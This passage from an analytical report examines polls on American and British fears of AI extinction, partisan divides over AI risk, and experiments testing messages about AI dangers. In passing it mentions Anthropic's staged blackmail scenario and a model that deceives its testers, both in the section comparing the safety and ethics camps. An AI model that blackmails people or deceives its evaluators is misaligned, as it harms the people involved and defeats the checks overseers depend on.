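| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025, 1,770 adults | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity at some point in the future? | 53% likely |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, spring | 17 February–20 March 2026, 1,330 adults | What will AI's impact on the US be over the next ten years? | 42% negative |
| *The Argument*, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
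| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer | 16 June–19 July 2026, 1,320 adults | Same as in the spring | 39% negative |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |

The table paraphrases the questions. Its percentages don't form a trend, apart from the two Annenberg results, because every other row measures something different.

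### After September 2026

Worry about AI seems to have increased. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) concluded this from a poll taken on 18–21 September. The evidence that more people came to believe AI could cause human extinction is weaker. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, states that the warnings "did move the numbers" and cites a Politico poll from the following week, but gives no earlier result for the same question.

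Other opinions barely moved. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Before the November midterm elections, voters still cared most about the economy and living costs. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about eight in ten registered voters wanted the cost of living to be one of Congress's highest priorities, and about seven in ten wanted the same for ending the war with Iran. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that respondents to an AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). AI may still have risen from a low position, but only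 a repeat of *The Argument*'s questions could show whether its 6% has grown.

Protests have grown from a very small base. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety, according to SmarterArticles. On 17 September, nine days after Coxon's posts, only about two dozen people rallied outside a technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). A nationwide protest followed in October, which KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered from outside OpenAI's headquarters.

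Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that around 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November and hundreds joined a London march on 5 December. The environmental group Extinction Rebellion helped organise the December march, which also opposed new data centres, so not all the marchers were there because of extinction risk.

In mid-October, SmarterArticles wrote that "Nothing happened" in response to the warnings. The November rally suggests this was premature, although 1,000 people is very few compared with the tens of millions of American voters who think extinction is likely, according to *The Argument*'s figures. But turnout is a poor measure of how much an issue matters to people, because it depends on who organises a march and where. Most people who care about the cost of living have never marched about it.

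### Five explanations

Shallow answers may explain some of the gap between how many people fear AI and how few rank it as a priority. Many people have never thought about extinction by AI until a pollster mentions it, and they may agree with whatever sounds plausible. Yahoo/YouGov offered five predictions about AI, and a majority called each one likely. In that poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% that it would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Those figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% must have said both. The two predictions are compatible, since people sometimes lose control of things less clever than they are, but it is an odd combination to expect. The poll also found that 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but only 47% expected its effect on humanity to be mostly negative, so at least 6% thought destruction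 likely without expecting a mostly negative effect.

People's general opinions of AI are more stable than this. The Annenberg researchers compared the same people's answers from spring and summer. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship), close to the 0.66 for how often people said they had used AI in the past month. The surveys didn't cover opinions about extinction, so those may be less stable.

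Another explanation is that people believe the danger is real but see nothing they can do about it. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the film *The Terminator* and told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". People who dislike a proposed data centre can go to a planning meeting, which may help explain why opposition to data centres grew so quickly. But helplessness can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary voters can't end a war with Iran either, and most still wanted Congress to make it a priority.

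Extinction may also seem remote from daily life. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 47% expected AI to be mostly bad for humanity, but only 32% expected it to be mostly bad for their own lives. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, almost half thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, compared with about 35% who thought so for the average American. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until voters see its effects themselves. He points out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but do not oppose a ban in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

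Distance explains the low ranking of extinction better than the low ranking of AI as a whole, because many people already expect AI to cause harm in everyday life. In the summer Annenberg survey, 58% expected it to have a negative effect on jobs, 61% on children's safety online and 69% on privacy.

Distrust could discourage people from making AI a political priority, since they may see little point in demanding action from institutions they expect to fail. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos finding that most voters think neither the administration nor Congress takes the risks seriously enough. However, voters also distrust politicians on the economy, and it still comes first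 in nearly every list of priorities. In October 2025, 60% disapproved of Trump's handling of the economy and 64% had an unfavourable view of Congress.

Finally, voters may be reasonably discounting an uncertain claim. Someone can think extinction is likely in the next few centuries and still want the next Congress to deal with rents. Experts disagree about the risk, and a voter who knows this may be less sure of her own view. This explanation works less well for people who expect a catastrophe within their children's lifetimes. It would also be more convincing if people treated other extinction risks the same way. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% of Americans picked nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of human extinction. If the people who fear nuclear war also rank it as a low priority, the gap between fear and priority has little to do with AI in particular.

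All five explanations could be partly true. A survey that returned to the same people several times could help to separate them:

| Explanation | What the survey should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Shallow answers | Many people change their answer about extinction within months, or choose "not sure" when they can |
| Nothing to do | People rank AI higher after learning of a specific way to influence policy |
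| Distance from daily life | People rank AI higher once it affects their own job, family or town, even if their view of extinction stays the same |
| Distrust | Among equally worried people, those who trust a party or regulator to act rank AI higher |
| Reasonable discounting | People rank AI higher the sooner and more probable they think a catastrophe is |

Researchers could test the second explanation by telling a random half of the participants about a way to act. The others are harder to test. People who lose work to AI, for example, may differ from other people in ways that also affect their politics.

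### Who makes policy when few voters care

Politicians can more easily ignore public opinion on an issue that few voters prioritise. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. But a senator who votes against such standards loses few supporters if hardly anyone chooses a candidate on the issue. AI companies, by contrast, have a lot at stake in each clause of a bill and can pay people to follow it. Trade unions and safety nonprofits can do the same, so a small campaign group may have more influence on an issue that gets little attention than on one where many groups are competing. The public's broad wish for regulation therefore leaves most of the details to the organisations that get involved.

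Politicians still have reasons to talk about AI before it becomes a top issue. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), the political scientist Matt Levendusky says there are "real potential rewards to either party" for convincing voters that it has the right approach to AI. Engagious (2026) found that people supported AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a candidate wouldn't have to persuade voters of the risk of extinction first. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres already feature prominently in major races.

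Opinion can also become politically important suddenly. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that AI will become a priority for voters only after a crisis. Jain thinks anyone who claims to know the political consequences is lying.

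Rising public concern can make politicians address a subject without persuading them to agree with the public. Within days of Coxon's posts, reporters' questions had pushed Trump to take a position on human extinction, and he ended up calling the fear a hoax.

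## How audiences divide over AI risk

In the United States, worry about AI and support for regulating it are common in both parties. But since 2023 liberals have become much more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity, and Democrats and Republicans have switched positions on whether they trust the technology. Researchers and campaigners also have an older dispute among themselves, which doesn't follow party lines.

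### Three kinds of division

Issue polarisation happens when groups move further apart in what they believe or want on an issue. To show it, a pollster has to ask the same groups the same question on at least two dates and find that the gap has grown. One poll can show that Democrats and Republicans disagree, but they may have disagreed just as much ten years ago.

Affective polarisation happens when groups come to dislike and distrust each other, whether or not their beliefs differ much. Supporters of rival football clubs, for example, can agree on almost everything and still dislike each other. Researchers often measure this by asking people to rate how warmly they feel towards the other side from 0 to 100. For AI, they would have to ask people who fear a catastrophe and people who don't how they feel about each other, then ask again later to see whether their feelings had changed.

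Partisan sorting happens when people bring their views into line with their party's. Suppose a town has 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, and 50 of each want a new nuclear power station. The parties then take opposite sides, and a year later 80 of the Republicans and 20 of the Democrats want it. The town is still split 100 to 100 over the station, but the parties are now 60 points apart.

Parties can polarise on an issue through sorting, because events affect one party's supporters more than another's, or because some people change party to suit their views. Researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly to tell these causes apart. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) did this in its spring and summer surveys, though a few months gives people little time to change sides.

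### Who has become more worried

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. The issue became polarised because liberals grew more worried, while conservatives' concern barely changed. The comparison leaves out moderates and doesn't show when the gap opened between those two dates.

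Some of the 17-point gap may have existed before Coxon's posts. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, a survey from February and March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. That question didn't mention AI, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable.

By contrast, Travis M. reported on the website Clearer Thinking that, in data from October 2025, political alignment had no statistically significant effect on Americans' overall concern about AI. Conservatives were only slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. The study covered 16 worries, including scams and misinformation, and a measure of overall concern can hide a difference over one of them. The parties' views may also have diverged in the following year.

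How concerned Republicans appear depends partly on how strong an opinion the question asks for. In late September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans told YouGov that the risks of AI were very serious. In an AP-NORC poll that month, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, Labow reports. The partisan gaps are similar (24 and 22 points), but the first result makes most Republicans look unconcerned, while the second shows that most want AI to develop more slowly. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, was not among them. She told Ortutay and Sanders that AI would be overused and could make people lazy, but that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

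### A reversal of trust

In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans expressed confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Republicans had become the more confident party, but the gap between the parties had grown only from 11 points to 12. Confidence across the whole population stayed at about 46%.

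Trust in AI to serve the public may depend on who seems to be in charge of it. Joe Biden was president during the earlier survey and Donald Trump during the later one. Americans' opinions of the economy often flip when the presidency changes parties, with each party's supporters becoming more optimistic once their side is in power. A similar effect would explain why trust moved by almost the same amount in opposite directions in the two parties, but Rutgers didn't test this. The survey's participants came from online panels rather than a random sample, but that probably doesn't explain a swing of 11 or 12 points in each party.

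The same survey found far less disagreement about strict regulation, which 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans supported. This is compatible with the reversal of trust, because people can trust a technology and still want rules for it. Many airline passengers, for example, trust aeroplanes because they know somebody inspects them.

In April 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably, while 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents viewed it unfavourably. Independents were the most negative group, so general opinions of AI don't follow a simple left-to-right order.

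### The Politico poll

The week after Coxon resigned, Politico published the most detailed poll on AI extinction risk and party affiliation. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online on 13–15 September (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Asked to rate the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. Another 22% thought the risk very small or non-existent (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

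| Answer | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Pause development to reduce the risks | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Keep building more advanced AI for its benefits | 31% | 28% | 40% |

Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain. The ten-point difference between them therefore comes from people who called the risk significant or moderate. Landymore's title exaggerates these results, since "moderate" was the most common of the three answers and a person can consider a risk moderate without being terrified.

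The two groups of voters differed slightly more on policy than on how much risk they saw. Harris voters preferred a pause to further development by 30 points. Trump voters preferred it by only four, which could be a tie given sampling error. Among Trump voters, 60% saw a moderate or greater risk but 44% chose a pause, so at least 16% saw that risk without choosing a pause, as did at least 12% of Harris voters.

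Competition with China helps to explain why someone might accept the danger of AI but reject a pause. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Americans were split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind other countries, and that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. A single poll can't establish the causal claim in the title, because Trump voters may oppose a pause out of fear of China, or they may mention China because the president does.

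Wording matters here too. When Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach that manages potential risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose the careful approach, including majorities of every group. Voters could choose it without accepting that America would fall behind, whereas Politico's question included the downside of caution.

Politico also asked about the AI leaders who were warning that their technology could kill humanity. About half of the public thought these leaders believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI seem more powerful or important. Most Americans in the Quinnipiac University Poll, however, had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies, so many people apparently consider them honest about the danger but unfit to deal with it.

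### What has polarised

Democrats and Republicans differ most over Trump's handling of AI policy. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September and found that 86% of Democrats disapproved of his handling of it, compared with 18% of Republicans. But 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans said they prioritized safety over innovation.

| Opinion | Left | Right | Gap | Earlier gap | Source |
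|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% | 17 points | 3 points, right more concerned | YouGov |
| Confident in AI to act in the public interest | 44% | 56% | 12 points | 11 points, left more confident | Rutgers University |
| Wants strict regulation | 62% | 57% | 5 points | Unknown | Rutgers University |
| Puts safety before innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 points | Unknown | *Trump and AI* |
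| Wants a pause | 58% | 44% | 14 points | Unknown | The Express Tribune |
| Disapproves of Trump's handling of AI | 86% | 18% | 68 points | Unknown | *Trump and AI* |

"Left" and "right" mean liberals and conservatives in the first row, Harris and Trump voters in the row about a pause, and Democrats and Republicans in the other rows.

Supporters of the two parties have moved further apart in how much they worry about AI causing human extinction. The party whose supporters trust AI more has changed, but the gap in trust has not widened. Voters disagree most about the president's performance, though this mainly reflects what they already think of him. Supporters of both parties want regulation. They differ more about a pause in AI development, but there are no earlier figures to show whether that difference is growing.

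Democrats and Republicans also agree on some specific questions about regulation. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) cites three polls from 2025 in which voters of both parties overwhelmingly opposed letting federal law override state AI rules. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats and Republicans gave similar importance to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats cared more about the environment.

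None of these polls measured affective polarisation over AI, because none included a question about how people felt about those who disagree with them. Americans' dislike of the opposing party is well documented, but it hasn't clearly extended to AI. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of the people in each party said their own party would handle AI better, and roughly three in ten in each trusted neither. More people would presumably have chosen their own party if AI had become a matter of party loyalty.

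### What happens when a party disagrees with itself

Trump's "hoax" remark was the strongest elite cue of September, but other Republicans contradicted it. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis said, "It's not a hoax." Senator John Kennedy spoke of a "Terminator risk" that AI systems could become something like an independent species. Senator Kevin Cramer called the president's stance "the least popular position in America". These lawmakers are a small, self-selected share of the more than 250 Republicans in Congress, but they gave Republican voters a respectable way to disagree with Trump.

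House Speaker Mike Johnson defended President Trump by narrowing what Trump had called a hoax to the idea that everyone will be dead in ten years. Hubinger and Hinton had given much weaker warnings, in which 10% was a plausible chance. Under Johnson's reading, a loyal Republican can agree with Trump and still support precautions.

Audiences had received conflicting cues before, when Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

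The September polls suggest that many Republicans hadn't adopted Trump's view. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure. At least 15% wanted safety to come first but believed Trump put innovation first. But the polls are a poor test of the hoax remark's effect, because Public First was already interviewing people when he made it and none of the pollsters had asked the same Republicans the same questions beforehand.

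The remark also cannot explain the reversal of trust, since Rutgers finished its survey on 1 August. Trump's longer record of promoting AI could have contributed, either by reassuring conservatives who would otherwise have become as worried as liberals or by putting liberals off the technology. Such a reaction among liberals would have a precedent in climate change, where the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that Republican voters became more sceptical partly in response to what Democratic politicians said.

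To test cues properly, researchers have to randomly assign who sees which one. Sophia Pink and colleagues did this in 2021 with unvaccinated Republicans. Those who saw prominent Republicans endorse the covid-19 vaccine became more willing to get it than those who saw Democrats endorse it. An equivalent study for AI would show Trump's remark to some Republicans, Tillis's reply to others and neither to the rest.

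The closest evidence on AI comes from focus groups in July and August 2026, described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The researchers told participants that Musk, Altman and Amodei had all warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't, although Musk had campaigned for Trump. Focus groups are small, and the warnings came from businessmen, so the result is weak evidence of how voters respond to their own party's leaders. It does suggest that the same warning can persuade one side more than the other.

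### Evidence borrowed from climate and vaccines

Identity-protective reasoning means judging evidence by whether accepting it would put a person at odds with their group. A farmer whose neighbours all scoff at climate change has little to gain by accepting it, since his opinion won't affect the climate but could lose him friends. In 2012, the law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues found that Americans who were better at science and arithmetic were more divided over the risk of climate change. This counts against the deficit model, which predicts that knowledge brings people together. It doesn't prove that people twist the evidence, because well-informed partisans may just know more of their own side's arguments.

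If people reason in this way about AI, the gap between the parties should be widest among those who know most about it. Rutgers researchers gave participants a quiz of 12 statements about AI, so they could compare the parties' answers among high and low scorers. The average score was 48%, about what a person would get by tossing a coin, so the quiz may not distinguish people who know about AI from those who guessed well.

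Selective exposure is the tendency to choose news that fits what one already believes. People on either side of the AI debate can find such news. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Townhall readers could learn that Hinton had been wrong about radiologists, while Zeteo readers saw nine experts warning of extinction. But none of these polls included a question about where people got their AI news, so they don't show whether readers chose only one kind.

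In 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested the effect of one-sided news by paying regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month. Afterwards the viewers were more likely to believe, for example, that other countries had controlled covid-19 better than the United States. Watching different news can therefore change people's beliefs, at least about a subject that both channels cover constantly. AI was a much smaller story until September 2026, and coverage of it may have had less time to diverge between channels.

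Climate research may also be a misleading guide, because people don't divide over AI in all the ways they divide over climate. The University of Chicago's energy institute, EPIC, asked Americans how concerned they were about the environmental effects of several industries (*Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*). Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every industry, but the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

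### Explanations that don't need party loyalty

Some of the difference between the parties may come from people's experience of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported that in spring 2026, half of employed Democrats were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 41% of independents and 32% of Republicans. If Democrats more often work in offices, where AI can already do many of the tasks, they may have better reason to worry. They might also worry about their jobs because they already dislike AI.

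Familiarity with AI may also affect people's views, but it doesn't seem to reduce worry much. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026) found that very liberal people were more likely than very conservative ones to have tried AI (71% against 61%) but less likely to use it regularly (18% against 28%). Their lower regular use could just as easily be a result of disliking AI as a cause of it.

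Evidence from other countries would help separate these explanations, because their politicians have taken different positions. If party cues cause the gap, it should reverse in a country whose leader warns about AI, with the leader's supporters more worried than the leader's opponents. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* shows that British concern also grew around the September warnings. But it describes the population as a whole, so it can't show whether supporters of different parties have diverged.

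### Safety, ethics and acceleration

Experts and activists divided over AI risk before voters did. Their three main camps are existential safety (people who fear a loss of control), AI ethics (critics such as Gebru who focus on present harms) and the accelerationists.

Each camp relies on a different kind of evidence. Ethics researchers mostly study systems already in use. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong up to 35% of the time for darker-skinned women and less than 1% of the time for lighter-skinned men. Safety researchers worry about systems that don't exist yet, so they depend more on theory and on staged tests such as Anthropic's blackmail scenario. Accelerationists point to the benefits people would lose if AI were delayed. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023, Marc Andreessen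 called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

A person can believe at the same time that face-recognition software treats black women unfairly, that a future system might escape control, and that AI will cure diseases. But members of each camp often see the other camps as competitors for attention or as obstacles, and the names they use make it harder to combine their views.

"Doomer" covers both people who think extinction is nearly certain and people who put the chance at 5% and want better safety tests. Accelerationists use "decel", short for decelerationist, for almost anyone who wants limits on AI. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, whose ideas they trace partly to eugenics. The term groups people who want to stop AGI with people who want to build it as soon as possible.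 Andreessen's manifesto instead groups "existential risk" with "tech ethics" as parts of a campaign against technology.

Both groupings are partly accurate. Safety campaigners and accelerationists often both expect AI to transform the world, which many ethics researchers doubt. Safety and ethics researchers both want to restrain AI companies. But a label can lead people to assume that those who share one belief share the rest, so a safety researcher who has never read about transhumanism may be asked to defend it.

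Personal attacks add to the problem because people can't refute them with evidence about AI. When LeCun accused the heads of rival laboratories of lobbying, and when critics went through Coxon's private life, the targets could defend their motives or ignore the attack, but neither response would help establish how dangerous AI is. Attacks also make it harder to concede a point. An ethics researcher who admits that loss of control is worth studying may seem to be siding with people who have called her work a distraction from the real danger. Affective polarisation would be expected to develop this way, but the evidence here consists of individual quarrels, and nobody has measured whether the camps dislike each other more than they used to.

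The reaction to the 2023 pause letter shows that people who disagree about AI risk can still agree on some policies. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors, whose paper the letter had cited, replied with a critical statement. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including systems for marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it, and pointed out that they had already proposed similar measures. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, and they objected to talk of powerful digital minds. The two sides could have campaigned together for marking synthetic media without agreeing on whether such minds were coming.

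Ethics researchers and accelerationists also share a suspicion that big companies will use fear of AI to win rules that protect them from competitors. Andreessen compared the situation to Prohibition, when sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers made money from the ban. He concluded that governments should leave AI developers alone, while Gebru wants stronger regulation of the same companies.

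Safety and ethics researchers have more common ground on practical measures. Independent inspection can uncover a biased hiring program as well as a model that deceives its testers. Whistleblower protection helps an employee who has seen either problem, and legal liability gives a company a reason to fix both. Accelerationists are the least likely to accept such measures, but even they have reason to support good security, because a stolen or runaway model could lead to the restrictions they oppose.

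Most of the public doesn't belong to any of these camps. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own. Members of the camps have argued for years over which of these dangers deserves attention, but 91% of respondents thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI.

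## What experiments show about messages on AI risk

Polls have found that liberals worry more than conservatives about AI ending humanity, but they don't measure which words would change anyone's mind. To find out, campaigners, academics and communications firms have run message tests, which show people different messages and compare their reactions. Two of these tests compared extinction with other dangers of AI, and extinction came last in both. Yet in September 2026, warnings of extinction drew tens of millions of views and a response from the president, so either the tests were wrong or they measured something other than how much attention a message gets.

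### How a message test works

The most informative experiments assign people to groups at random, show each group a different message and then ask everyone the same questions. For example, 500 people might read that AI threatens jobs, 500 that it threatens humanity, and 500 nothing. If 40% of the first group, 34% of the second and 30% of the third then said they would sign a petition, the jobs message would have added ten percentage points and the extinction message four. Random assignment means the groups should otherwise be alike. Hoes and Gilardi used this design to test the distraction hypothesis.

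Cheaper study designs show less about a message's effects. In a forced-choice test, people pick the best and worst of several messages, which ranks the messages but doesn't show whether any of them would change what people do. In a before-and-after survey, an audience answers the same questions before and after hearing an argument. Unless a second audience hears something else, researchers can't easily tell how much of any change came from the argument. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen, which shows researchers which sentences they like.

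Message tests usually measure reactions immediately, and someone who feels alarmed at the end of a survey may no longer feel that way a few days later. People also don't always act on the concerns they express. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that about half of Britons use AI every week despite their worries. Test participants usually read one message on its own, whereas in a busy news week they would see it alongside rebuttals, jokes and a president calling it a hoax.

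Many of the people who run these tests want a particular result, or at least a useful one. This affects which messages they test and how they describe the most successful ones, though it doesn't make their findings wrong.

### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

Campaigners cite the test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) more than any other. Its two lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the others for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want the public to demand rules that would reduce catastrophic risks from AI. They had already concluded from other research that talking about extinction wouldn't achieve this, and ran the test to check.

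The team wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions online. For each question, they saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. The team wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

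Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. People tended to reject the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and those about existential risk ranked last.

The scores show how often people picked a message as best rather than worst. On the simplest version of such a scale, a message shown 1,000 times, picked as best 300 times and as worst 200 times, would score +10. A score of zero means people picked the message as best and worst equally often. These scores aren't effect sizes in the usual sense, because there was no control group that saw no messages. The jobs message could have ranked first whether all 18 messages made people much more likely to act or none of them did.

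The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second-last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. *messages frames and messengers*, a forum post by a communications specialist, repeats the abstract's exaggerated claim.

Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy message could also make a whole theme look unpopular. A message about an AI therapist lowered the mental-health score considerably, and without it the theme would have scored about zero. A clumsy message may also have lowered the score for existential risk. It is also unclear whether the winning theme would lead to political action. People in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

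Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised test in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, describes the results. After reading about AI's harms, people were most willing to act on environmental damage, which scored 100 on the study's index. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. A top score of exactly 100 suggests the index measures each harm against the others, so extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act on it.

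Unlike Seismic's test, this one included a real action, and more than a quarter of participants signed a petition for AI regulation. Signing takes a few seconds, but it is better evidence than a promise to sign. The lab had wanted results that campaigners could use immediately. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *how to mobilize people on ai risk*, listed the risk that messages might work only in a controlled setting.

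The entrepreneur's account isn't always reliable. It says Seismic found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues, citing the same foundation's survey, describe concern as steady at around 60%. It also compares PauseAI's London march of about 300 people with a petition of more than 1,800 signatures against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. This exaggerates the difference in enthusiasm, because marching takes much more time than signing a petition. But Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who strongly opposes such campaigns, describes what appears to be the same study in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* and also reports that the extinction message largely failed.

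The two tests had different results for which message works best, partly because they included different messages. Seismic tested none about the environment, so an environmental message couldn't come first. Americans and Britons may also care about different things.

The length of a message matters as well as its subject. In an experiment published in 2021, Bingaman and others showed some people a sentence warning that AI would disrupt lives and could end humanity. Among those who saw it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who did not. A framing experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 found larger effects with mock news articles of just over 400 words. About 3,000 Americans took part in May 2024. People who read about AI's dangers scored 0.67 points lower on support for developing it, on a seven-point scale, than people who read only a definition of AI.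 An article about AI's benefits raised support by 0.24 points.

The article on dangers also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. But it covered subjects such as jobs, health care and education rather than extinction, and it combined so many arguments that nobody can tell which worked. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, so the effects may be smaller for people who only skim the news.

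### Why people might resist warnings of extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages fail. One is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore catch people's attention and then put them off.

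Seismic's results fit this explanation poorly. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet messages about them did better than messages about inequality. In the focus groups, people who talked about children kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. Those deaths seem to have made the subject more compelling. The theory is also in some doubt, because Many Labs 4, a project in which a group of laboratories reran one of its classic experiments, didn't find the expected effect.

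Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every seven months, as METR's measure of task length did for several years, is about 380 times as large after five years. Someone who extends the first doubling in a straight line will expect it to be less than ten times as large. Experiments have found this mistake even among highly educated people. It could explain why a scenario like AI 2027 feels unrealistic, since most of the change comes near the end. This explanation applies less to a short message that mentions extinction but not the speed of progress. A reader may also understand exponential growth but doubt that AI progress will stay exponential.

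The last explanation is that people can't connect extinction to their own lives. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which is called the self-reference effect. Most people can picture losing a job, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This explanation fits the success of messages about jobs better than it fits the rest of the ranking. Mental health is more personal than weapons of mass destruction but scored lower, and people without children still ranked messages about children second.

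Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected American opinion about nuclear war. They reply that nuclear war wasn't abstract in 1983, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the explanation harder to test, since almost any successful warning could be said to describe something close enough to people's experience.

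The authors acknowledge that they took all three explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that these apply to AI. To test the first, researchers could describe the same AI takeover to two groups, but have people die in one version and survive but lose power to the AI in the other. If thoughts of death are the problem, the second version should be more effective.

A simpler explanation is that most people don't expect AI to cause extinction. In *The Argument*'s poll, 27% of voters thought it likely. If most readers doubt a warning, they will seldom find it the most compelling of four, regardless of how they feel about death.

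### What September 2026 changes

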